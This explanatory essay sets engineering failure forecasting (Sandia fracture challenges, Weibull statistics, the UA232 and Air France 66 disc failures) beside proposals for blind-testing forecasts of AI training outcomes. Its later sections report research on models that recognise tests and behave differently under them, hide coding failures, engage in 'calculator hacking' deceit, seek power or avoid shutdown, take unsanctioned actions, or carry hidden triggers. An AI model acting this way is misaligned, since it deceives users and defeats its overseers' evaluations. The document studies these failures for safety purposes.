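In May 2012 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, challenged engineers to predict how a steel plate would tear under a steady pull. It published drawings of the plate, which was about 3 millimetres thick and had a blunt notch with three holes near it, and supplied the results of standard tests on the same steel. Thirteen teams had four months to predict the path of the tear, and the force and the width of the notch opening when each of the first two cracks began. Sandia tore no plates until it had issued the challenge, so the organisers didn't know the answers either.

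Nearly every team predicted the force at the first crack to within the scatter of the experiments, but only a few did the same for the opening. The force was easier to predict because it hardly changes around that point, so a team could misjudge when the crack started and still get the force right. For the second crack, seven teams got the force right and one got the opening right. Only one team gave consistently accurate answers to the numerical questions, and even that team failed to predict a long stretch in which the force held steady at about 5,500 newtons.

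In tests at three laboratories, supposedly identical plates also tore along different paths, 12 along one and four along another. Most of the plates were slightly outside the machining tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, and the path seemed to depend on the resulting width of the strip of metal between the notch and one of the holes. No team had varied the dimensions in its blind predictions.

For the second challenge, in 2014, Sandia used a titanium alloy, supplied the measured dimensions of the parts and added shear tests. These tests showed that a standard model fitted to the pulling tests alone overestimated the stress needed to deform the alloy in shear, which was about 12% lower. Ten of the 14 teams predicted the right crack path, but only 17 of all the teams' 84 force predictions fell within the measured range. The teams' own error bounds reached that range for another 16. Some errors had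 little to do with fracture. Several teams made the part more than 10% too stiff, mostly because they represented the loading pins badly. One team reported the force at a single point of its computer model instead of adding up the forces at all the points.

The third challenge used 3D-printed steel bars with internal cavities, and the teams received X-ray scans of the bars. All 21 teams correctly predicted where the crack would start and what path it would take. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the models had matured and that teams had adopted good practices from earlier rounds. However, the teams' predictions of the force after the bar began to fail still differed greatly.

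| Extension of the bar | Measured force (kN) | Lowest prediction (kN) | Highest prediction (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.2 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.2 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.5 | 0.03 | 9.0 |

Nineteen of the 21 teams predicted the force to within 10% of the measured value at 0.25 millimetres, but only one did at 1 millimetre. Two of the best teams stayed within 2% up to 0.75 millimetres, then predicted forces 11% and 14% too high. A forecast of RL could easily be accurate early and wrong later too, so success over the first few hundred updates would be weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate at update 3,000.

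In the fourth challenge, which tested puncture instead of tearing, teams had to predict how fast an object must travel to break through an aluminium structure. *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer) reports that five teams from Sandia predicted speeds of the right order of magnitude, but the speeds varied widely and all five teams underestimated the damage.

### The World-Wide Failure Exercise

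Each Sandia challenge tested many teams on one design, so a team could do well partly by luck. The World-Wide Failure Exercise tested each theory on many cases involving composite laminates, which are stacks of thin layers of fibre and plastic. Their failure is hard to predict because the fibres can snap, the plastic can crack or the layers can separate.

Hinton, Soden and Kaddour (1999), who organised the exercise, divided it into two parts. In Part A, the originators of each theory published its details and its predictions for a standard set of cases. In Part B, the organisers compared the predictions with experiments. *A comparison of the predictive capabilities of current failure theories* (Hinton, Kaddour and Soden, 2002) reports the main comparison, which tested 12 leading theories on 14 cases.

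Kaddour, Hinton and Soden (2004) later added five theories, tested on the same cases. By then the comparison with experiments had been published, so a late entrant could have known the answers. The organisers' next exercise used new cases and harder conditions. *The background to Part B of the Second World-Wide Failure Exercise* (Hinton and Kaddour, 2013) describes tests of theories under three-dimensional stresses. A third exercise had 13 problems, with an emphasis on how damage develops.

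The second exercise also led to a dispute about what one of the theories predicted. Its organisers reported that "Christensen's theory" gave some of the lowest predictions in six of the cases. Christensen (2012) wrote to them objecting to their account of the theory. A test of training theories could avoid such disputes by requiring each entrant to submit a program as well as a description.

### A blind test for training

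For a challenge on neural network training, the organisers could start from one SFT checkpoint, 10,000 impossible coding tasks and a fixed method for judging whether an answer hides the failure. They should first try this method on old runs, to avoid the kind of scoring problem that arose in Sandia's first challenge. That challenge defined the start of a crack as a visible 0.1-millimetre surface crack. In the experiments, the cracks began inside the plate with an audible pop and usually reached the surface later, so some of the predictions were hard to score.

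Next, the organisers would train perhaps a dozen models with different rewards and data, and give the forecasters all the results for calibration. They would then choose new training recipes for the test. Some should lie within the range of the earlier runs, such as a brevity bonus halfway between two earlier ones. Others should lie outside it, such as a much longer run, new training data or a grader that the model can cheat. Accurate forecasts for the first group would show only that the theory can interpolate between known results.

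Forecasters receive the SFT checkpoint, the rewards, the training prompts and the settings, but nothing from the test runs. Before the first update, they submit their forecasts and the program that produced them. The organisers publish a cryptographic hash of each submission, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Someone outside the team should also run the program before the deadline to catch mistakes such as wrong units. If a theory needs measurements from during the run, such as at update 300, the organisers should score it separately, because a laboratory couldn't use it to decide whether to start a run.

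Each recipe needs runs with several random seeds, since the seed alone made a large difference in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. With one run per recipe, nobody could tell whether a forecast failed because of the theory or because of chance.

Finally, the test should compare the theory with simple baselines. The simplest assumes that nothing changes after SFT, so the final rate of hidden failures will equal the starting rate. Another applies the average change in the calibration runs to every new run. A third uses a small model trained with the same recipe and assumes that the large one will change by the same factor. If a theory can't predict better than these baselines, the laboratory has no reason to take the extra measurements it requires.

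### A scored example

The laboratory's limit for hidden failures is 0.5%, so the forecasters could give a probability f that each run will finish above it. The *Brier score* for a run is

(f − o)²

where o is 1 if the run finishes above the limit and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by saying 0%.

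Suppose the organisers test four recipes with four seeds each. The SFT checkpoint hides 0.2% of its failures, so the "nothing changes" rival gives each run only a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, to allow for measurement error. The results below are invented.

| Recipe | Theory's forecast | Runs above the limit | Theory's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar reward, new prompts | 10% | 0 of 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
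| Twice as many updates | 30% | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Larger reward for confident reports | 80% | 3 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| New grader that the model can cheat | 20% | 3 of 4 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Average | | | 0.22 | 0.40 |

For the last recipe, three runs each contribute (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the theory's score and one contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.49.

The theory easily beats the "nothing changes" forecast, but it does only slightly better than a forecaster who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. On the new grader it scores much worse than 0.25, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on it for graders of that kind. More than two-thirds of its advantage over the rival comes from the reward for confident reports. The organisers should therefore use any further compute to test more recipes before adding seeds.

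The Brier score doesn't measure how far a run finishes from the limit, so the organisers should also score the factor by which the predicted and measured rates differ. Very rare failures need a different kind of test, because nearly every run would have no failures to record.

### Forecasts of behaviour fixed in advance

The closest real example forecasts a model's behaviour after release rather than training outcomes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used the rate of each kind as its forecast for real use. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its hypotheses and scoring rules in advance and froze its forecasts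 before looking at the real rates, although it had updated its software after the model's release.

One baseline forecast that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer than this baseline to the real rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer on eight of 11. It was closer on three of the other nine.

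The largest error concerned a form of deceit called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. They calculate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mismatch was the same sort of mistake as the badly represented loading pins at Sandia, and it could have led to the release of a model that deceived users far more often than expected.

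Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before the outcome was known, chose the scoring rule in advance and compared their method with simple baselines. But the method needs the finished model, so it can't help anyone decide whether to start a training run. They also tested only one model per release, with no repeat runs from other seeds. They warn that their results, which come from successive GPT-5 models, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. OpenAI has since included forecasts from deployment simulation in its system card for GPT-5.6, so outsiders have a record to check.

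Work on training has met other conditions. Reflection predicted reward gains in 318 runs with a constant fitted to a single run, and Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the effects of DPO from the data and the starting model. Either group could test its method blind by sealing its forecasts before someone else carries out the runs.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a steel bar, which carries the same load in a testing machine as in a bridge, a model may behave differently in a test and in real use. RL can widen that difference during the run that a theory has to forecast.

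In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of o3's RL training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned that the task might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, this share stayed at zero. *Metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, rose on both kinds of test.

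One of their tests, which closely resembles the laboratory's, gives the model an impossible coding task and checks whether the model falsely claims success. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples from late in the capabilities training and 58.3% of samples from the released model.

To see what this could do to a forecast, let a be the share of test answers in which the model acts as if it were in a test. Let u be the rate at which it hides failures when it doesn't act this way, and v the rate when it does. Then

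measured rate = (1 − a)u + av

Suppose that u stays at 1% throughout the run, v is zero, and a rises from 2% to 62%. The measured rate then falls from 0.98% to 0.38%, which is below the laboratory's limit. A theory could predict this fall exactly and outperform every rival in a sealed test with many seeds, yet the laboratory would release a model that hides failures in real use at twice the permitted rate.

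This is close to a worst case, because a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misbehaviour stayed common in several tests with a lot of metagaming. On one test, where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the late capabilities checkpoint and release, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

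Other researchers have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's remarks about being tested had little influence on its behaviour. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested whether 25 models comply with requests at different rates when they think they are being observed. Only five showed a gap above 1%. Even a smaller gap could matter here, because the laboratory's limit is 0.5%.

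The laboratory can't settle the question by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). A model can also stop writing down its suspicions. In a test that pressured o3 to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late capabilities checkpoint and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

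More realistic tests give better evidence. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models, each acting as a coding assistant inside an AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part. None of the models could reliably distinguish the test transcripts from real ones, so the result is better evidence than a clean record on an obvious test, though it covers only the scenarios the team thought of.

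Realism can be dangerous when the model has tools. In July 2026 the same institute ran cybersecurity tests with access to the live internet. Its report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), describes 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. Williams and colleagues avoid this risk by having another language model imitate the tools' responses. With a basic imitation, a judge shown one real and one simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

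The blind test for training should therefore require forecasters to predict two rates for every run, the rate of hidden failures on ordinary test tasks and the rate on disguised copies of real tasks. The organisers would measure how well the final model can recognise each set as a test and, if the model is released, compare both rates with the rate in real use. If the two rates diverge during training, a theory that predicts only the rate on ordinary tests is validated only for those tests. If the organisers can't build any set of tasks that the final model fails to recognise as a test, they should withhold a verdict about real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator did this, declining to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

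## Forecasting rare failures

A blind test can score a forecast that a model will hide 0.25% of its failures, but not a forecast that the model will disable a safety monitor once in 2 billion sessions, because nearly every run would record zero. Engineers have the same difficulty with parts that almost never break, and have learned, partly from accidents, that a theory can predict a material's average properties well and still be badly wrong about when a part will fail.

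### Why larger parts are weaker

The stiffness of a ceramic rod is an average over the whole rod, so one small flaw hardly changes it. The rod's strength depends on its worst flaw, because a crack that starts there spreads through the rest of the rod. A larger rod has more flaws, so its worst flaw is likely to be more severe.

The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull worked out the size of this effect in 1939. Suppose a small test piece survives a stress σ with probability

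S₀ = exp[−(σ/σ₀)^m]

Here σ₀ is the characteristic strength, the stress that 37% of test pieces survive. The exponent m, the Weibull modulus, is high when all the pieces break at nearly the same stress and low when their strengths vary a lot. Now think of a large part as N test pieces joined together, so that the whole part breaks if any piece does. If the pieces fail independently, their survival probabilities multiply:

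S = S₀^N = exp[−N(σ/σ₀)^m]

The large part's characteristic strength is therefore σ₀/N^(1/m). With a modulus of 10 and a part 1,000 times the volume of the test piece, N^(1/m) is 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so the part has half the strength of the test piece. A stress of half σ₀ breaks one test piece in 1,000 but 62% of the large parts. Both have the same stiffness, so a model that predicts stiffness perfectly would not predict this difference.

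The forecast is also very sensitive to m. At the same stress, 22% of the large parts break if m is 12, and 98% break if m is 8. An engineer who breaks 15 test pieces can estimate m only to within about ±2.

If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, the risk from a year of an AI model's use can be described with weakest-link statistics. Each session is a link, and if each fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting through n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A model that looks almost perfect in 10,000 tests may still be very likely to fail at least once in 200 million sessions.

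### When deformation concentrates in a band

Most metals are more forgiving than ceramics, because a spot that starts to give way stretches and passes some of its load to its neighbours. But this protection can disappear. As someone stretches a metal bar, the bar gets thinner, which weakens it, and the metal hardens, which strengthens it. Hardening wins as long as

dσ/dε > σ

where σ is the force per unit of the bar's current area and ε is the strain, measured in small steps from the current length. Any section that has stretched further than the rest is then stronger, so the next bit of stretching happens elsewhere and the bar stays even. Once thinning wins, the section that has stretched most is the weakest, and it takes nearly all the stretching that follows. Engineers call this *localisation*.

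Suppose a bar is 50 millimetres long and all further stretching happens in a band 1 millimetre wide. If the bar gets half a millimetre longer, its average strain rises by 1%, but the strain in the band rises by 50%. In a bar twice as long with the same band, the same stretch raises the average by only 0.5%. The average now depends on how much metal outside the band the sample includes, so no sample is a representative volume any more. Simple computer models have a related fault, in which the band shrinks to the width of one grid cell and a finer grid makes the part break more easily. Engineers deal with this by adding the band's width to the model as an extra variable.

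Harmful behaviour can concentrate in a similar way, as it did in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. The average rate then depends on the mixture of test prompts, and a larger test set with the same mixture wouldn't remove that dependence.

### United Airlines flight 232

On 19 July 1989, about an hour after a United Airlines DC-10 left Denver, the engine in its tail broke apart. The aircraft lost all three hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

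The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to the engine's fan disc, a titanium forging that holds the large blades at the front. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), General Electric had calculated that a disc free of defects would complete at least 54,000 flights before a fatigue crack began. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divided this by three as a safety margin and approved the disc for 18,000 flights, but this one broke after 15,503.

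The disc had a defect. While the titanium was molten, one small spot absorbed too much nitrogen and became a hard, brittle inclusion. The final stages of manufacture probably knocked out part of this inclusion, leaving a cavity about 1.4 millimetres wide and 0.4 millimetres deep on the surface of the disc's central hole. Most of a sound disc's life passes before any crack starts, but this disc cracked almost at once, so it lasted only as long as the crack took to grow.

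General Electric's calculation may have been quite accurate for ordinary discs. Several had nearly reached 18,000 flights, and nobody had reported cracking. The model lacked a variable for the size and position of the worst inclusion, so the approved margin covered variation among ordinary discs but not a disc with a dangerous inclusion.

Inspection should have made up for this. Staff had checked the disc six times with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks, most recently 760 flights before the accident. The inspector missed the crack at that last check, although it was about 12 millimetres long and the NTSB later found traces of the dye's ingredients inside it. The inspector may have missed it because the disc hung from a cable through its central hole, and the cable hid part of the surface unless the disc was turned.

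If each inspection misses a crack one time in ten, and the misses are independent, all three inspections miss it one time in 1,000. But if a cable hides the same spot every time, three inspections are little better than one. A laboratory that runs three test suites built from the same kind of contrived prompt has the same problem, because all three can miss the same failures.

Manufacturers had already begun to melt the titanium three times instead of twice, which dissolves more inclusions. General Electric recalled the six discs still in service that, according to its records, came from the same ingot, and found a similar inclusion in one of them. The NTSB recommended a *damage-tolerance* approach, in which engineers assume that the part already contains a flaw just too small for the factory's inspections to detect. They calculate how fast a crack would grow from it and schedule inspections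 to catch the crack in time. General Electric estimated, for example, that a 2.5-millimetre crack in the most highly stressed corner would reach a critical size in 1,500 flights. If inspections can detect a crack of that size, inspecting every 500 flights would give about three chances to find it.

### Air France flight 66

On 30 September 2017, an outer engine of an Air France Airbus A380 lost its fan over Greenland. The aircraft landed safely in Canada with 521 people on board. Searchers took 21 months to find the crucial piece of the fan hub under the ice. The BEA's *Accident to the AIRBUS A380-861 equipped with Engine Alliance GP7270 engines* (2020) reports that the titanium hub broke after 3,534 flights. Its approved life was 15,000 flights, the point at which one hub in 1,000 was expected to have a crack 0.8 millimetres long.

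The crack had started just below the surface, at the bottom of a slot that holds a fan blade. The manufacturer's method predicted at least 38,500 flights before a crack would start there, but the investigators estimate that this one started after about 1,880. The prediction was about 20 times too high, even though the method was based on more than 600 test pieces and 17 full components.

This time the crack began in a *macro-zone*, a cluster of grains whose rows of atoms point in nearly the same direction, and no foreign material was involved. Forged titanium always contains such clusters, but this one was about ten times larger and more intense than average. Titanium can also creep, or deform slowly, at room temperature under a sustained load, which makes cracks start sooner in the clusters. Engineers had known about this effect, called *cold dwell fatigue*, in other titanium alloys since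 the 1970s, but they thought this alloy was immune, partly because parts made from it had flown for so long without trouble.

The life model therefore lacked two variables, the size of the worst cluster and how long the load lasted on each flight. After the accident, Pratt & Whitney, which had designed the hub, tested samples from similar hubs and found that holding the load for two minutes cut their life by a factor of 6.1. In a simulation, a ten-minute hold made the loss 30% greater, which would bring the factor to about eight. The BEA suggests that the samples' small size explains much of the remaining gap, since a small sample is unlikely to contain one of the rare large clusters.

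Weakest-link statistics also help to explain why the crack started at the slot bottom. The stress there was below the hub's peak, but a larger volume of metal carried a fairly high stress. With a modulus of 10, a region at 85% of the peak stress with ten times the volume is about twice as likely to fail first as the region at peak stress, because 10 × 0.85¹⁰ is about 2.

But Weibull's formula would still have underestimated the risk of failure, because it assumes that a large part is made of the same material as the test piece. Larger fans need larger billets of titanium, which forging may deform less, leaving larger and more intense clusters. AI developers should expect something similar, since a larger model or a longer training run may bring new kinds of flaw as well as more chances for the old ones.

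Before searchers found the hub, the manufacturer thought that a tool had probably damaged it during maintenance. The manufacturer calculated that a surface mark 0.38 millimetres deep could lead to failure in 3,500 flights, and inspectors had found marks as deep as 0.36 millimetres on other hubs. This explanation was wrong, even though it matched the timing of the failure almost perfectly. A theory that gets the timing of one rare failure right may therefore still be wrong about its cause.

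By 2001 the FAA had guidance on damage tolerance, based on earlier failures, with curves for how often inclusions of each size occur in a part. According to these curves, the chance of an inclusion large enough to break this hub so early was about 1 in 10,400. But the guidance covered only hard inclusions, so a hub could comply with it and still break because of a cluster.

Nobody can yet detect these clusters without cutting up the part, so operators inspect hubs for cracks every 330 flights, using electrical and ultrasonic tests. The crack in the Air France hub grew for about 1,650 flights, so this schedule would have given roughly five chances to find it, although it would have been very small at first. By March 2020 the inspections had found no cracks in other hubs. Engineers are also building life models that include the clusters, and these predict the life of test pieces to within a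 factor of two. The engine maker has since updated its systems to allow for cold dwell fatigue, according to Air Freight News.

Another manufacturer had already changed the load limits for its parts in this alloy in 2010, after a component test three years earlier. It did not share its findings with other engine makers until after the Greenland hub was examined. AI laboratories that discover a new way for training to go wrong could easily make the same mistake.

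### Rare inputs and rare runs

A failure can be rare in two ways. A trained model may misbehave on only a few of the inputs it receives, or a training recipe that usually produces safe models may occasionally produce an unsafe one because of an unlucky random seed. Testing a model on more prompts helps a laboratory find the rare inputs that make it fail, but does not show whether other models trained with the same recipe would be safe.

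For rare inputs, ordinary testing soon reaches a limit. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. For the safety monitor, the limit was one failure in 2 billion sessions, so the staff would need about 6 billion clean tests, or 30 years of use at 200 million sessions a year. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is a demanding condition in itself.

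### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that ends without a failure still contains information, because some prompts come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to make forecasts for many more prompts than they test. For each prompt they measure the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that an answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They then give the prompt a score:

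ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst prompt among n, they set the share to 1/n and solve:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

pₙ = exp[−exp(−ψₙ)]

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. If the staff had sampled one answer to each of their 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no failures.

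The main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the tested prompts, which assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed.

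| Quantity forecast | Typical error of the extreme-value method | Typical error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the large set | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The baseline does badly because its curve mostly describes ordinary prompts, which are of little use for predicting the worst ones. The extreme-value method also makes safer mistakes, since it underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

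Although the forecasts were off by an average factor of 50, the average error was less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. A laboratory that wants an upper limit accurate to within a factor of ten would usually get one, but it wouldn't know which forecasts were less accurate than that.

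Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy its own weights elsewhere. They gave it multiple-choice questions under different setup instructions, such as to help with medicine or sales. Even when no instruction in the test had made the model choose the bad answer, the method typically forecast how often it would do so across the larger set of instructions to within a factor of 11. The baseline was wrong by a factor of more than 12,000. They acknowledge that the model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

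In most of these experiments, the researchers could calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gave to a particular answer. Disabling a monitor may take dozens of actions, and there are many ways to do it, so a laboratory would have to sample complete attempts. With 100 attempts per prompt, it can't measure a probability much below 1%. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, with 10,000 prompts, forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. That experiment covered only substances for which none of 100 prompts succeeded more than half the time. If fewer than ten prompts for a substance succeeded even once in 100 attempts each, the researchers made 500 attempts per prompt instead.

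The method has never been tested on a gap as large as the laboratory's. The larger sets in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, while the laboratory has to extrapolate from 1,000 prompts to 200 million sessions, a factor of 200,000. The experiments also drew both sets from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and some deliberately search for prompts that break it.

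### Estimating failures from a model's internals

Another approach is to calculate the failure rate from the network itself. Suppose an alarm goes off when a weighted sum of many independent, normally distributed inputs is more than six standard deviations above its average. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate that this happens about once in a billion trials, without seeing it happen. Testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without an alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that.

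The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, hopes to do something similar for whole models. Under the plan one of its researchers described in 2026, staff would record each new structure as it forms in the weights during training. They would use these structures to improve an estimate of how often the model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

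The estimate must be *mechanistic*, a word that the researcher admits has no clear definition yet. The usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose each whole number up to 2³⁰ is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. If 1,000 sampled scores add up to +30, ordinary sampling gives an average of 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is based on the assumption that one number's score gives no information about the others, so it counts every unsampled score as zero and divides 30 by 2³⁰, which gives almost exactly zero. This is a much better estimate if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, ARC expects the failure to have some structure behind it, which researchers could find and add to the estimator.

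The organisation's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that every network design has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling, on average over random weights. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, the organisation has an algorithm that follows the statistics of the inputs from layer to layer and estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling.

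The work is least complete, however, for trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. ARC's researcher says the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of using learned structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The result for simple networks also controls the absolute size of the error, which must be smaller than one in 2 billion to confirm a failure rate that low. An estimator that beats sampling by a modest factor would therefore still need far too much computation.

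Another gap is that the team has spent little time on real data so far, so a laboratory couldn't yet use this approach to decide whether to release a chat model. The researcher argues that people can safely learn about real inputs from samples, because training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers but has not shaped the outside world. This seems right for most users but is less convincing for attackers, who choose their prompts because they are unusual.

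### How much training runs vary

Even if a laboratory knew one model's failure rate exactly, it could not predict from that how the next training run would turn out. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sent
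ences testing, for example, whether a copy wrongly inferred "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer", scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary less. But the two Olmo runs from Golechha et al. also differed only in their seed, and one framed a colleague in 65% of cases, the other in 39%. Their log-odds differ by 1.07, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.75. If the rate of hidden failures varied as much, a recipe that typically produces a 0.25% failure rate would exceed the laboratory's limit of 0.5% in nearly one run in five. Two runs give only a very rough idea of the spread, but a forecast that gives no range for variation between seeds would clearly be overconfident.

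The sampling limit is much stricter for training runs than for prompts. If four full runs all turn out well, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of such runs would go wrong. To lower that bound below 5%, it would need 59 good runs in a row. No laboratory will repeat its largest run 59 times, so it would have to use small models, or rerun the second half of training from a checkpoint with different seeds. Rerunning the second half reveals only the variation that arises after the checkpoint, and nobody knows how well the variation among small models predicts the variation among large ones.

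The staff can learn more from each run by recording the rate of hidden failures, as in measuring elicitation probabilities, instead of just whether that rate passed the limit. Sixteen small runs would give a reasonable estimate of the spread in log-odds, unless the recipe is near a threshold like the one where agents either learned a new action or kept their old habit.

### Behaviours that nobody sees at the start

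The forecasts of how behaviours spread during RL begin with a measured prevalence. If a behaviour appears in none of 10,000 answers from the SFT checkpoint, its true rate could be 0.01% or one in a trillion. This difference can matter a lot after a long run. If the odds of the behaviour double every 100 updates, they grow about a billionfold over 3,000 updates. A behaviour that started at 0.01% would then appear in almost every answer, while one that started at one in a trillion would appear in about one in a thousand.

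| Prevalence at the SFT checkpoint | Expected failures in 10,000 answers | Prevalence after 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.00001 | 52% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.000001 | 10% |
| One in a trillion | 0.00000001 | 0.1% |

All three models would pass the same test. The table also assumes constant-rate growth, and under the Beam form none of these behaviours would grow noticeably. The choice of closure therefore matters most where a laboratory has no data to base it on.

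The staff also cannot measure the selective advantage of a behaviour that never appears, since they have no rewards to compare. If they can imagine the behaviour, they could write a few dozen answers that show it and give them to the grader. If these answers score higher than honest ones, the staff know before training that the reward is unsafe. They could also calculate the probability that the checkpoint gives to each of these answers, even if it is as low as one in a trillion. The sum will underestimate the behaviour's probability, because there are many other ways to word the same deception, but it gives a starting point where sampling gives none.

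This does not help with a behaviour nobody has thought of. Reflection presumably did not foresee how its model would exploit the judge, and the engineers who certified the A380's hub believed cold dwell fatigue did not happen in that alloy.

### When to trust the tail

Extrapolation works best when the rare failures have the same cause as the near misses. If all prompts for a dangerous recipe must overcome the same tendency to refuse, and differ only in how well they are worded, there is good reason to expect a smooth tail. If a separate mechanism causes the rare failures, the same curve can be useless for predicting them.

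In the earlier example, the worst prompt in 100,000 was forecast to have a failure probability of 1.7%. Suppose the model has also learned a hidden trigger from its training data, which appears in one prompt in 100,000 and makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. The ten highest scores would then lie on a straight line and the fit would look excellent, but in a year of 200 million sessions, the trigger would cause about 1,800 failures that the forecast left out.

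The laboratory would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. It can do better by searching contexts where a separate mechanism is likely, such as those that resemble odd parts of the training data, and fitting a separate tail for each context. It should also use its first 1,000 prompts to forecast the next 100,000, then run those and compare. A good match would support extrapolating somewhat further, but not to 200 million. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast during deployment, which would also help when users change what they ask for.

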